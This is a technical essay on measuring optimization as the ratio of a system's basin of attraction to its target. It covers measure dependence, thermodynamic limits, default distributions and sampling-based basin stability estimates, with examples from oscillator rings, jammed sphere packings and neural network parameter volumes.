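Using entropy instead still requires choosing how to assign sizes to sets of states. For continuous variables, the most natural version of the formula, differential entropy, depends on the coordinates and can be negative. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the coordinates, but only because it compares a distribution with an underlying measure that someone has to supply.

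### Extra variables

Dummy variables that the system keeps resetting to zero can shift the score without any change of coordinates. With k binary registers, which are memory cells that hold 0 or 1, each start in B comes in 2ᵏ versions, but the runs all end with the registers at 0. If the target includes only states with those zeros, then:

new score = log₂(2ᵏ|B| ÷ |T|) = k + old score

Twenty idle registers would raise the square-root program from 10.1 to 30.1 bits.

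Stuart Armstrong, another writer on LessWrong, described a similar problem with Yudkowsky's measure, crediting it to the commenter Tim Tyler. An agent has to print a whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ outcomes and the agent scores 33 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the agent scores 66 bits, though printing 0 is no harder.

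The commenter who raised dummy variables suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space. This removes the idle registers, because one can predict the estimate without them. It doesn't help with a program that overwrites a 64-bit variable with 0, since the variable does have 64 bits. It also gives little guidance on whether to count stored numbers or measure length, because both descriptions are short.

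The same commenter wanted a limit on how much observers with different models can disagree about optimization, similar to the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, but suspected that this was impossible. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, but the theorem guarantees that changing the language alters it by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. The commenter's suspicion seems right, because the theorem only limits disagreement about the length of a description. Two state spaces with almost equally short descriptions, such as those of an 8-bit and a 64-bit variable, can still give very different scores.

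Another repair is to let the target depend only on the variables that matter to the goal. If nobody cares what the registers contain, the target should include every setting of them. The target then grows by the same factor of 2ᵏ as the basin, and the score doesn't change. This is the best of the repairs, since it also gives a sensible score when the registers do matter. A program whose job is to wipe k registers should get k bits for it. However, someone has to decide which variables matter, and that decision doesn't determine how to weight the ones that remain.

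The commenter's last suggestion was to consider how many other optimizing systems would have the same target. This also requires a measure, but on systems rather than states. An 8-bit variable has 256 states, and a rule for changing it assigns a next state to each one, so there are 256²⁵⁶ possible rules. Only one of them sends every state to 0 in a single step. If all rules count equally, resetting the variable scores 2,048 bits instead of 8, which makes the problem much worse. If short programs count for more, the reset scores very little, because "set it to 0" is about as short as a program can be. That matches the intuition that resetting is easy, but the score then mostly reflects how simple the rule is.

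A more modest approach is to compare two systems that have the same target, without giving either an absolute score. The size of the target cancels, and the difference in bits is the logarithm of the ratio of their basin sizes. The size of this difference, and so whether it matters, still depends on the measure. Making the square-root program's steps ten times as large shrinks its basin, which lowers its score by 1.6 bits when measured by length in x, 4.9 bits by length in x³ and 0.07 bits by counting stored numbers with the stopping rule.

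### Dynamics that preserve size

Some measures, such as counting states, give a score of zero to every system with finitely many states in which no two states lead to the same next state. The rule of such a system only shuffles the states, so it can never bring eight of them to one. The system therefore can't gather its basin into a target with fewer states and keep it there.

The same is true of any measure that the dynamics preserve. Let F be the rule that takes each state to where it will be after a time t, and let F⁻¹(A) be the set of states that will be in A at that time. The dynamics preserve a measure μ if μ(F⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every set A that has a size. Now suppose that every state in the basin B is in the target T after time t, and that T has a finite size. All of B then lies inside F⁻¹(T), and so:

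μ(B) ≤ μ(F⁻¹(T)) = μ(T)

The basin includes the target and is no larger than it, so the two have the same size and the score is zero.

The starting states don't all need to reach the target by the same time, provided that the system stays in the target once it has settled there. The set of starting states that have settled by any given time is no larger than the target. As that time increases, the set grows to make up the whole basin, so the basin can't be larger than the target either.

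The proof doesn't apply to a system that only passes through its target. The second hand of a clock will soon cross the stretch between 12 and 1, a twelfth of the dial, wherever it starts. If crossing that stretch counts as reaching the target, the basin is the whole dial and the score is log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, even though rotation preserves the length of every arc.

Liouville's theorem states that the dynamics of a closed mechanical system without friction preserve volume in the space of all positions and momenta of its parts, where momentum is mass times velocity. For example, as a frictionless ball rolls in a valley, a patch of starting states stretches and bends but keeps the same area, so a large patch can't end up inside a smaller one.

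Friction shrinks the area. If drag slows the ball in proportion to its velocity, at a rate γ, then every area shrinks by a factor of e^(−γt) in time t, whatever the shape of the valley. The basin's image can't fit inside the target until its area is no larger than the target's, which takes at least ln(|B| ÷ |T|) ÷ γ. With γ at 0.1 per second, a score of 10 bits needs at least 69 seconds.

But friction is only a summary of what happens to the molecules in the ball, the ground and the air. If the state includes all of those molecules, as Flint asks, the system is closed again and the theorem applies. If we measure a closed system by physical volume, no tree, building crew or ball in a valley can score above zero for reaching its target and staying there. Flint's time limit doesn't change this, because the proof only requires one moment when the whole basin is in the target.

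Physical volume is an awkward candidate because, under this measure, a complete description of a closed system shows no narrowing. Physicists still have good reasons to prefer it, since it doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the positions, as long as the momenta are defined to match.

A commenter on Flint's essay reached the same conclusion through entropy. Entropy tends to increase, so the commenter argued that no closed physical system can have a target smaller than its basin. A tree complicates the case because it absorbs sunlight and gives off heat, so the commenter replaced it with a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of soil and air. Atoms can form a grown mushroom and its waste heat in vastly more ways than they can form the original soil, nutrients and spores. The set of possible arrangements therefore gets larger as the mushroom grows, even though a growing mushroom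 is surely an optimizing system if a growing tree is. The commenter thought that a different configuration space might match our intuition that a mushroom is more special than dirt, but saw no rigorous way to choose one.

### Grouping states and leaving out the heat

One way to assign sizes is coarse-graining, which groups the detailed states, or microstates, into fewer macrostates that an observer can tell apart. The score then comes from counting macrostates.

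Suppose there are 1,000 microstates. Three each form their own macrostate, and the other 997 look the same to the observer, who calls them "spread out". A shuffling rule can send all three special microstates into the spread-out group. The system then scores 2 bits if we count macrostates, because it has gone from four possibilities to one, but only 0.004 bits if we count microstates.

Under the shuffling rule, the group still holds 997 microstates, so whenever three enter, three others have to leave. The observer will therefore see the system stay spread out only about 99.7 percent of the time. This fits Flint's wording, which requires only a tendency. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* bases its analysis on this kind of grouping, with probabilities for moving between macrostates that still reflect the underlying reversible physics.

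Another reader of Flint's essay asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since it tends towards an even temperature from almost any starting pattern. If we divide the bar into ten segments and record one of ten temperatures for each, there are 10¹⁰ patterns, of which ten are even, so the bar scores 30 bits. If we count microstates instead, it scores almost nothing, because nearly all arrangements of its atoms' energy already look even. The reader thought Flint should have judged the universe by macrostates too, because people care about them and naturally divide things up that way. On that view, the universe is a strong optimizer.

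Coarse-graining makes positive scores possible, but the score depends on how the observer groups the states. Recording the bar's temperature in twenty segments instead of ten raises the score from 30 to 63 bits, much as the longer printer did. Coarse-graining can also give a system a higher score for spreading out, as it does with the bar.

The other answer is to leave part of the world out of the description. Let the full state consist of the system we care about and its surroundings. The system starts anywhere in B, and the surroundings start somewhere in a set E₀. At the end, the system is in T and the surroundings are somewhere in a set E₁. Since the full dynamics preserve volume, the final set must be at least as large as the initial one:

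|B| × |E₀| ≤ |T| × |E₁|

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives:

log₂(|B| ÷ |T|) ≤ log₂(|E₁| ÷ |E₀|)

A system can therefore score any number of bits, provided its surroundings spread out by at least as many. When the ball settles, the molecules around it absorb the difference as heat. Similarly, *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* argues that total entropy cannot fall under reversible physics, so optimization can lower only a subsystem's entropy.

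If the surroundings could start anywhere in E₁, the limit would be zero bits, so they have to start in some narrower condition, such as with a charged battery or with air cool enough to absorb heat. Flint suggests assuming an outside power supply, which is one way to meet this requirement.

Both answers deal with the mushroom. If the state includes only the shape of what is in the box, spores scattered in many different ways all lead to a mushroom, and the waste heat is left out. Another reader pointed out that humans and robots also heat their surroundings, so a system can increase total entropy and still be an optimizer. The objection still has some force against Flint, because he wanted to study complete physical systems, and the narrowing appears only after someone decides which details to ignore.

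### What would have happened anyway

One candidate measure is the default distribution, which gives each set of outcomes a size equal to its probability without optimization. Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change these probabilities. For example, a starting value is between 1 and 2 exactly when its cube is between 1 and 8, so the two ranges have the same probability.

A default also prevents some absurd scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined ranking the laws of physics continuing to hold above a vast number of ways they might break. If there were a million ways, simple counting would give anyone with that preference 20 bits for doing nothing. A sensible default puts almost all the probability on the laws holding, so the score is close to zero. The commenter argued that people who try to do without a default will end up using one anyway while pretending that it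 is objective. Counting states in the square-root program, for example, uses a default that rests only on how the number format's designers chose to space the numbers. Storing the program's estimate in single precision, a shorter format, would lower its score from 15.6 to 12.7 bits if we ignore the stopping rule.

Choosing a default is harder. The LessWrong wiki once explained 20 bits as a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to find its equal. In his 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" meant. In another post, he showed that the number of bits can depend greatly on the answer. Getting the best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 3 bits. But suppose we also count lotteries over those outcomes, such as a 50 percent chance of the best and a 50 percent chance of the worst, and spread the probability evenly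 over all possible lotteries. Certainty of the best outcome is then a single point in a continuous space, so the same achievement is worth infinitely many bits.

Armstrong also objected that the bits show how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that in such a case the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction, and that the measure is right to show this. The bits can also miss the difficulty of the search, as they did with the single hill and the many hills. Another commenter gave the example that subtraction counts for as many bits as finding values that make a logical formula true, if a random guess is equally unlikely to succeed at both. No efficient general method is known for the logical problem.

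Abram Demski thinks the default is artificial for a different reason. Yudkowsky described being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where he could predict that they would arrive without being able to predict the turns. To measure the friend's optimization power, we might compare the friend with a driver who turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route leads to the airport, a random driver gets there on average once in 59,049 trips. Arriving therefore counts as 15.8 bits of optimization.

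But Yudkowsky doesn't believe his friend drives at random. If he is 95 percent sure they will arrive, then arriving is worth 0.07 bits by his actual beliefs. To get the higher number, he has to forget that his friend is competent while still remembering the streets, the car and everything else. Demski doubts there is a general recipe for this. He suspects any such recipe would need a way to detect agents, since you have to identify an agent before you can forget it. He concludes that the measure is useful for checking an agent someone has already found, but not for finding one.

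This objection is especially a problem for combining a default with Flint's approach. No separate part of his example tree does the optimizing, so it is unclear what to forget. If we remove the whole tree, only a patch of soil is left. We could then measure how often trees appear without a tree already there, but not how much a seedling narrows down its own future.

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected that the measure describes the observer's knowledge. The better you understand how a system works, the less its results surprise you, so an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself would seem not to count as an optimizer. Alex Altair replied that the surprise is relative to what you would expect if no optimizer were present. Learning more about an optimizer makes its success less surprising to you without making it less of an optimizer. He also distinguished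 the measure from the definition. In his view, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the number of bits measures how much optimization there is, as length measures an object.

Another commenter wasn't satisfied, because length seems to be a fact about the object, while the number of bits depends partly on someone's beliefs. Their example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default could reflect this by making tacos less probable in deserts, but then working out the right default is "the entire problem".

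The most convincing reply in that discussion uses a room-tidying robot. Its builder thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so when the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. If the builder becomes surer that the room would have stayed messy, the score goes up, so more knowledge doesn't necessarily make optimization disappear. Anyone who objects to reasoning about imaginary worlds can instead set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them.

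With enough repetitions, such an experiment would replace the builder's beliefs with a frequency. Checking a probability of 1 in 2,048 would take thousands of rooms without a robot, and someone would still have to decide what counts as the same room. The experiment also works only if the optimizer can be removed without changing anything else. For a robot, a default distribution is therefore a reasonable choice of measure, as long as whoever reports the score also reports the default. Altair accepts that the score depends on this kind of choice, and gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. We could compare its arrival with all positions in the space around both planets, all outcomes that release as much energy as its fuel, or all orbits it could reach from its launch site with that energy. The more we assume about the rocket, the fewer bits we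 assign to its arrival.

### Sizes from description length

Altair also suggests Kolmogorov complexity as a quantity that doesn't depend on the observer. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, and he regards this as a fact about the ice and the water rather than about our knowledge. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he proposed that a system is being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working out the mathematics.

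Kolmogorov complexity is difficult to use in practice because no program can compute it in general, and the choice of programming language shifts it by a fixed amount. That shift may not matter for an ice cube, but it could easily exceed the 10 bits involved in the square-root program.

A more serious problem with defining optimization as falling complexity is that people often want complicated results. A blank page has a very short description, and a poet who writes a sonnet on it makes that description longer. A crew that builds an elaborate house from a neat stack of identical bricks also makes the description of the bricks longer. Under this definition, both have done the opposite of optimizing.

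Another way to use complexity is to give each state a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. A set's size is then the total weight of its states, and these sizes can go into the size ratio. For a program that overwrites a 64-bit variable with 0, this method gives a much lower score than measuring the drop in complexity. A typical 64-bit number has no description much shorter than itself, while 0 has a very short one, so complexity falls by nearly 64 bits and the program looks like a strong optimizer. With the weights, the program scores only a few bits, because 0 is so simple that it already has a large share of the total.

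Falling complexity has much the same limit as physical volume. Suppose a closed system has finitely many states and follows a known, reversible rule. Anyone who knows its final state and the elapsed time can run the rule backwards to recover the initial state. The initial state's shortest description can therefore be longer than the final state's by at most the few bits needed to specify the rule and the time. This limits how far the complexity of the whole system can fall, so a large drop in one part has to come with a rise elsewhere or a loss of information that the parts previously shared.

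## Estimating the size of a basin by sampling

The square-root program has one variable and a rule simple enough to solve by hand. Nobody can write down the basin of a power grid or a forest, but anyone with a model that runs from any starting state can estimate the basin's size by trial, much as a pollster estimates a vote without asking every voter. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, describe the usual procedure, which needs only a time limit added to it:

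1. Choose a region of the state space and a probability distribution over it. Together these act as the measure, so the result depends on them.
2. Draw N starting states independently from the distribution.
3. Run the system from each one up to the time limit and check whether it has reached the target.
4. Count the arrivals, M, and take M ÷ N as the estimate of p, the basin's share of the region.

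If the distribution is uniform over a region R, the part of the basin inside R has size p × |R|, and the score in bits is log₂(p|R| ÷ |T|).

Each run either arrives or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin, so the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). With 500 runs and p = 0.64, this is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500), or about 0.021. About 95 percent of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, here between 0.60 and 0.68. One standard error changes the score by only 0.05 bits, while a different measure can add several bits.

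The formula doesn't contain the number of variables, so 500 runs give the same precision for a system with 300 variables as for a system with one, although each run of the larger system may take longer.

Small basins take more runs to estimate accurately. If the square-root program is sampled from −1,000 to 1,000, the basin of +√2 takes up 1.1 percent of the interval. About six of 500 runs would arrive there, and the standard error would be 42 percent of the estimate. When the basin fills a small fraction p of the region, the relative error after N runs is roughly 1 ÷ √(pN). Reducing it to 10 percent therefore takes about 100 ÷ p runs, or 100 billion for a basin that fills a billionth of the region. If none of 500 runs arrives, the result shows only that p is probably below 0.6 percent.

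Calculating the score also requires the size of the target, which is often much smaller still. If a system has ten variables and the target allows each of them a hundredth of its range, the target's share of the space is 10⁻²⁰, and in practice no random start will land in it. The size of a box-shaped target can still be calculated by multiplying the lengths of its sides, but this doesn't work for a target without a simple shape, such as all the settings of a neural network that produce nearly the same behaviour.

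### Basin stability

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) named the share p "basin stability" in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. They interpret it as the probability that a system at rest in its target will return after a random push, possibly a large one, moves it to one of the sampled states.

They contrast this with linear stability analysis, which approximates the system's behaviour very close to the target to determine whether small displacements shrink, and how fast. They illustrate the difference with a marble on a bumpy track covered in honey. The curvature at the bottom of a dip determines how quickly the marble returns after a small push, but you can't tell from it how far away the next crest is.

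One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest, where trees return soil water to the air and so bring more rain for other trees. C is the share of the land under forest, r is the growth rate and x the death rate. New trees grow only if forest cover is above a threshold, C_crit:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC, if C is above C_crit

dC/dt = −xC, otherwise

The forest either settles at a cover of 1 − x/r or dies out and leaves savanna. A drier climate raises the threshold. With r = 1 and x = 0.4, the forest settles at 60 percent cover. If the threshold rises from 20 to 50 percent, the basin of the forest state shrinks from the top 80 percent of the range to the top half, and far less deforestation is enough to tip the system into savanna. Linear stability depends only on x − r, which stays at −0.6, so a small clearing regrows at the same rate as the climate dries, until the forest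 state disappears.

Basin stability can also fail to show the danger if the starting states are badly chosen. If they are sampled evenly from 0 to 100 percent cover, basin stability is still 0.4 when the threshold has almost reached the present cover of 60 percent, because every start with more forest than that counts as a return. If the starting states include only losses of forest, from 0 to 60 percent cover, basin stability falls to zero as it should.

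The larger example in Menck and colleagues' paper is a network of 100 Rössler oscillators. Each oscillator follows three equations that make it cycle chaotically, so a state of the network consists of 300 numbers. The target is synchrony, in which all the oscillators follow the same path. Menck and colleagues began with a ring in which each oscillator had eight neighbours and rewired a growing share of the links at random. Linear stability, measured by a number computed from the wiring, improves steadily as the links become more random, so random networks are best by that measure, but basin stability falls roughly exponentially.

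Real brains and power grids are more regular than random networks, which had puzzled researchers who relied on linear stability. Menck and colleagues conjecture that these networks evolved as a compromise between linear stability and basin size. Their simulations of Rössler oscillators support the opposing trends, but the evolutionary explanation is much less certain. Neurons and generators obey other equations, and short links also take fewer resources to build, which would favour regular wiring anyway. *Deeper but smaller* (Zhang, Skardal and colleagues, 2023) reports the same divergence in another model, where interactions among three or more oscillators at once increase linear stability but shrink the basins.

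Menck and colleagues averaged each network's basin stability over ten coupling strengths, which hides how it changes with coupling strength. The later *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) follows basin volumes as a parameter changes. In a similar network with a fifth of the links rewired, the share of starting states that synchronize rises from 0.3 to nearly 1 as the coupling gets stronger.

Basin stability also does not measure how the system returns to the target. If every start leads there, p is 1 however long the return takes. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) makes the measure depend on the path taken. In one example, it uses return time to measure stability in a model of the Earth's carbon cycle, where ordinary basin stability is always 1 because there is a single global attractor. The time limit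 in step 3 is a simple way to take return time into account.

### Where the volume lies in many dimensions

Sampling only near the target and extrapolating saves effort but can give a badly wrong estimate of the basin's size, as a long dispute about a ring of oscillators shows.

Picture each oscillator as the hand of a clock, pulled towards the positions of its two neighbours on the ring. If θᵢ is the angle of hand i, measured relative to the rotation they all share, then:

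dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The hands may all end up aligned, or each may end up slightly ahead of the last, so that the angles make q full turns around the ring. These "twisted states" are stable if |q| is less than a quarter of the number of oscillators, so a ring of 83 has 41 stable states, from q = −20 to q = 20.

In 2006, Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan drew random starts from the whole state space of a ring of 80 oscillators. They found that the basin size of a twisted state with winding number q falls off as e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later used a local method that also handles twisted states that random starts almost never reach. They calculated the distance from each state to the nearest saddle point on the edge of its basin, then treated the basin as a cube of matching width with one dimension per oscillator. The sizes they obtained fall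 off as e^(−4|q|).

Both results were open to doubt because the basins might not be cubes, and because covering an 80-dimensional space with even ten points per direction would take 10⁸⁰ points. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, ran a ring of 83 oscillators from up to ten million random starts. The estimates for |q| below 7 had already settled after one million starts, and they fitted e^(−kq²). At |q| = 6, which about one start in 3,000 reaches, the relative error was about 5 percent. Covering the space turned out to be unnecessary, because estimating a basin's share of it doesn't require a map. Plain sampling still had limits, since none of the ten million starts reached a state with |q| above 8.

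To test the cubes, Zhang and Strogatz then moved outwards from each twisted state in 1,000 random directions until they left the basin. They compared these escape distances with the distances from that state to the random starts that had led to it. The two sets of distances had essentially no overlap. Nearly all of a basin lies further from its twisted state than the point where a straight path outwards first leaves the basin. Cubes based on the escape distances would together fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, whereas the basins fill practically all of it.

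The basins have most of their volume far from their targets largely because most of the state space is far from any given target. Zhang and Strogatz measure the distance between two states as the root mean square of the angles between each oscillator's phases in the two states. For two random states, each angle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to π, so its square averages π²/3. With many oscillators, the mean square hardly varies, so almost every state is about √(π²/3), or 1.81, from any given twisted state.

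The basins also have to reach most of the way across the state space. If each one fitted in a box half as wide as the space, filling the space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, and there are only 41. Zhang and Strogatz compare a basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the target and long tentacles that wind between those of other basins. A straight line outwards from the target often leaves the basin and re-enters it further out, so the first exit doesn't mark where the basin ends.

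In *The size of the sync basin resolved*, Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025) later supported e^(−kq²) with simulations and a partly rigorous mathematical argument. They found that the number of turns stops changing early, before distant oscillators can influence each other. The number is therefore a sum of many nearly independent angles, and such sums follow a bell curve.

*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves all of this for a modified ring, where the pull between neighbours keeps growing until they are half a turn apart. For 10,000 oscillators, its formulas imply that the basin of the aligned state fills about 1.4 percent of the space. The largest ball around the aligned state that fits in the basin has a radius of 2.2, in ordinary distance without the averaging. A line from the aligned state in a typical direction first leaves the basin at about 52, but a typical point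 of the basin is 181 away. The ball's radius is the size of the smallest push that can take the system out of the basin, so a system can return to the aligned state after most large pushes and still fail to return after a small one in the wrong direction.

Local probing is still the right method for someone who expects only small perturbations, but it doesn't work for estimating the basin's volume.

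### Volumes too small to hit

Random starts eventually land in the larger basins of the ring, but in some systems every basin is tiny. Physicists ran into this problem with jammed packings, in which soft spheres are pressed together so tightly that they hold each other in place. The state is the positions of all the spheres. From a random state, the spheres move in whatever direction lowers their energy fastest until they come to rest in one packing. There are so many packings that counting how often random starts reach a particular one is hopeless.

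Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, studied packings of 32 spheres, whose basins have 93 dimensions. At the distances where a disordered packing's basin has most of its volume, only about one point in 10³⁰ belongs to the basin. Their curves are also consistent with a simpler shape than an octopus, since a 93-dimensional cube gives similar curves when measured from one of its corners.

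The way around the problem is to stay inside the basin instead of trying to hit it. A computer takes a random walk from the target and rejects any step to a state that doesn't lead back there. An imaginary spring of stiffness k pulls the walker towards the target. Let r be the walker's distance from the target and Z(k) the integral of e^(−kr²/2) over the basin. With no spring the integrand is 1 everywhere, so Z(0) is the volume of the basin. With a very stiff spring, of stiffness K, the walker never gets near the edge, and Z(K) has a known formula that doesn't depend on the basin's shape. Calculus connects the two:

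ln|B| = ln Z(K) + ½ ∫ (average r² at stiffness k) dk, from k = 0 to k = K

So we only need to measure the walker's average squared distance at a series of stiffnesses. None of these measurements relies on rare events, even if the basin fills only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space. Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011) used this method in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, and Martiniani and colleagues developed a more efficient version that also estimates the uncertainty of the result. The method takes a lot of computation, because checking each step of the walk requires a full run of the system.

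The number of jammed packings equals the total volume they occupy divided by their average basin volume. Xu, Frenkel and Liu point out that random starts find large basins more often, which biases the average. For example, if one basin has volume 9 and another has volume 1, nine starts in ten reach the large one, and the raw average is 8.2 instead of the true average of 5. Weighting each result by the inverse of its basin volume corrects this bias.

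Neural networks involve far smaller volumes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study the region around a trained network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) within which its outputs change by no more than a set amount. They call the size of this region the local volume. They note that the region is not a basin, which would contain the starting points from which training leads to networks that behave this way. In the size ratio, the local volume is closer to the size of a target set with a tolerance on behaviour.

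A basin's ordinary volume can be infinite, because some parameters have no effect on the outputs tested. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure its size as the probability that parameters drawn from the distribution used to initialize training fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is about 1.2 billion bits if we treat that distribution as the default. Yudkowsky's measure would give a lower score, because it would count every network that is at least as good, not only those with this particular behaviour.

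To get such a number, they pick random directions from the trained network and find the distance r at which its behaviour changes too much. In n dimensions:

volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 × average of rⁿ over all directions

The power n makes the average hard to estimate by sampling. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction in which the basin extends 1 percent farther contributes about 21,000 times as much, and these networks have up to tens of millions of dimensions. The average depends almost entirely on rare directions in which the basin extends far. A sample will miss these, so the plain estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose use information from the training process to sample these directions more often, and then correct for the oversampling. This method is very unlikely to overestimate the size by much, so a higher estimate is generally better,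 but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true size.

The method also counts only points that can be reached from the trained network in a straight line without leaving the region. That suits a compact region of similar behaviour, but it would miss the tentacles of the oscillator ring's basins. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the total probability of the initial parameters that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would measure an actual basin.

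### Basins that depend on the solver

All these methods assume that a simulated run ends where the real system would. Near the edge of a basin, a rounding error can send the run elsewhere. Schultz and colleagues tested how much this matters using a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries and so remain interleaved at any magnification. When they changed the number of digits the computer kept, some starting points led to a different outcome. The estimated basin stabilities hardly changed, with most staying within one standard error, presumably because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled.

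A second system had riddled basins, where every point of one basin has pieces of another arbitrarily close to it. The estimates for this system shifted by up to 50 percent. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the sampling at lower precision and comparing the change in the estimate with the standard error. If the change is larger, taking more samples won't fix the problem.

A poor choice of algorithm can cause more error than rounding. The basin of a jammed packing consists of the states that lead to it by steepest descent, the path that always goes straight downhill in energy. Following this path closely is slow, so most researchers used faster optimizers. FIRE builds up speed like a heavy ball, and L-BFGS estimates the landscape's curvature to take longer steps. Both stop at genuine packings.

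The optimizers FIRE and L-BFGS usually assign starting points to the wrong basins. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2025) compared them with CVODE, a program that follows the steepest-descent path accurately, on two-dimensional packings of soft disks. With more than about 64 disks, the optimizers almost never reached the right packing. In a slice through the state space for 128 disks, they assigned none of the 640,000 points to the correct basin. Their map of the slice was a scatter of small specks, whereas CVODE's showed fairly smooth regions. Suryadevara and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of fractal basins in these packings were artefacts of the optimizers.

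FIRE also overestimates the basin volumes. It counts some points just outside a basin as belonging to it, and in many dimensions a slightly wider shell adds an enormous volume, so the error grows with the number of disks. L-BFGS gave almost the same volumes, so agreement between two solvers is weak evidence that either is right. Earlier counts of jammed packings, including some by Frenkel and by Martiniani himself, are therefore probably biased, although the way the count grows with system size still seems correct.

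Flint's square-root program is a simpler example of the same problem. Exact steepest descent on (x² − 2)² leads from every positive start to √2 and never diverges. The alternating bands and the divergence from distant starts occur only because the program takes steps of finite length. These are real features of the program, so anyone grading it should include them, but they would be errors in a study of the function's own landscape. Likewise, FIRE's basins are correct for a computer running FIRE, but not for disks that slide straight downhill.

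To check a solver, Suryadevara and colleagues tightened its error tolerance until the packings it reached stopped changing. This kind of accuracy takes a lot of computing time. The slice for 128 disks took three weeks with CVODE and three hours with FIRE, and measuring a single basin's volume takes about a million such runs.

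## Measuring which perturbations a system tolerates

Basin stability moves the whole state at random and reports how often the system returns, so one weak direction can disappear in the average. Flint's two questions about robustness, along how many dimensions someone can perturb a system and how far along each, are more detailed. A procedure for answering them might look like this:

1. List the variables that could change, including any in the rules.
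2. Let the system settle at its target, change one variable by a set amount, and see whether the system returns.
3. Repeat with larger amounts and in both directions, recording every range from which it returns.
4. Change several variables at once, since a system may survive two changes separately but not together.

### The square-root program, pushed off its target

Flint's program halts when the slope is close enough to zero, and after that it can't correct any perturbation. Suppose instead that it keeps running and has settled at √2, about 1.41. If we push the estimate to the left by less than √2, it returns. A push of exactly √2 leaves it stuck at 0, where the slope is also zero, and a slightly larger push makes it settle at −√2. If we push the estimate to the right, the smallest push it doesn't recover from is about 14.5, which takes it past 15.87, and the next step then carries it across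 zero.

Larger pushes can be harmless again. A leftward push of between 17.3 and 22.4 moves the estimate so far that the next step brings it back to the positive side, and it returns to √2. The estimate also returns to √2 after a rightward push of between 19.6 and 20.7. Someone who tested only pushes of 20 would find the program safe in both directions and miss the failure at 1.5.

The step size, 0.001, is part of the program's rule rather than its state. Close to √2, each step multiplies the distance from √2 by 1 − 16 × step size, which is 0.984 for Flint's value. At a step size of 0.125, the multiplier is −1, so the estimate jumps from one side of √2 to the other without getting closer. Above 0.125, even a rounding error grows. With a negative step size, the program moves away from √2. The program therefore tolerates step sizes between 0 and 0.125, so the step size can grow more than a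 hundredfold from Flint's value.

But these limits hold only for one change at a time. Raising the step size to 0.1 does no harm by itself, and neither does pushing the estimate 1 to the right. When the two are combined, the push puts the estimate at 2.41 and the next step takes it to −1.28, from where it settles at −√2. For a given step size, pushes to the right start to cause failure once they take the estimate past √(2 + 1 ÷ (4 × step size)). The limit to the right therefore falls from 14.5 to 3.8 at a step size of 0.01 and to 0.7 at 0.1. The limit to the left stays at 1.41, so at a step size of 0.1 the system tolerates less of a push to the right than to the left.

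Testing every combination of perturbations becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 20 variables and ten perturbation sizes for each, changing one variable at a time takes 200 runs, while testing every combination takes 10²⁰.

Changes to the code are even harder to grade, because they have no natural measure of size. Replacing the minus sign in the update with a plus changes one character and drives the estimate away from √2, while renaming a variable throughout changes many characters and has no effect.

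### When the basin already gives the answer

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, was the reviewer who called Flint's phrase "despite perturbations" redundant. For a single push to the state, her objection takes one line of algebra. If the system is at a and its basin is B, then:

tolerated pushes = all d for which a + d is in B

This set is the basin, measured from a instead of from zero. A map of the basin is therefore enough to predict the outcome of any single push, including one that arrives while the system is still moving.

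A second push can arrive before the system has recovered from the first. In the square-root program, a leftward push of 1 takes the estimate from 1.41 to 0.41, and it needs about 150 steps to climb back above 1. An equal push within that time sends the estimate below zero, and the program doesn't recover. If the pushes come 200 steps apart, the estimate stays above zero after the second push, but it starts climbing again from a point lower than 0.41, and the third push sends it below zero.

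Steady pressure makes the gap wider. If something nudges the estimate 0.004 to the left at every step, the estimate settles at 1, where the program's correction cancels the nudge, and returns to √2 if the nudging stops. With nudges of 0.005, it crosses zero after about a thousand steps. The correction between 0 and √2 is never more than about 0.0044, so the program can't withstand a steady nudge larger than that, although it survives a single push more than 300 times as large.

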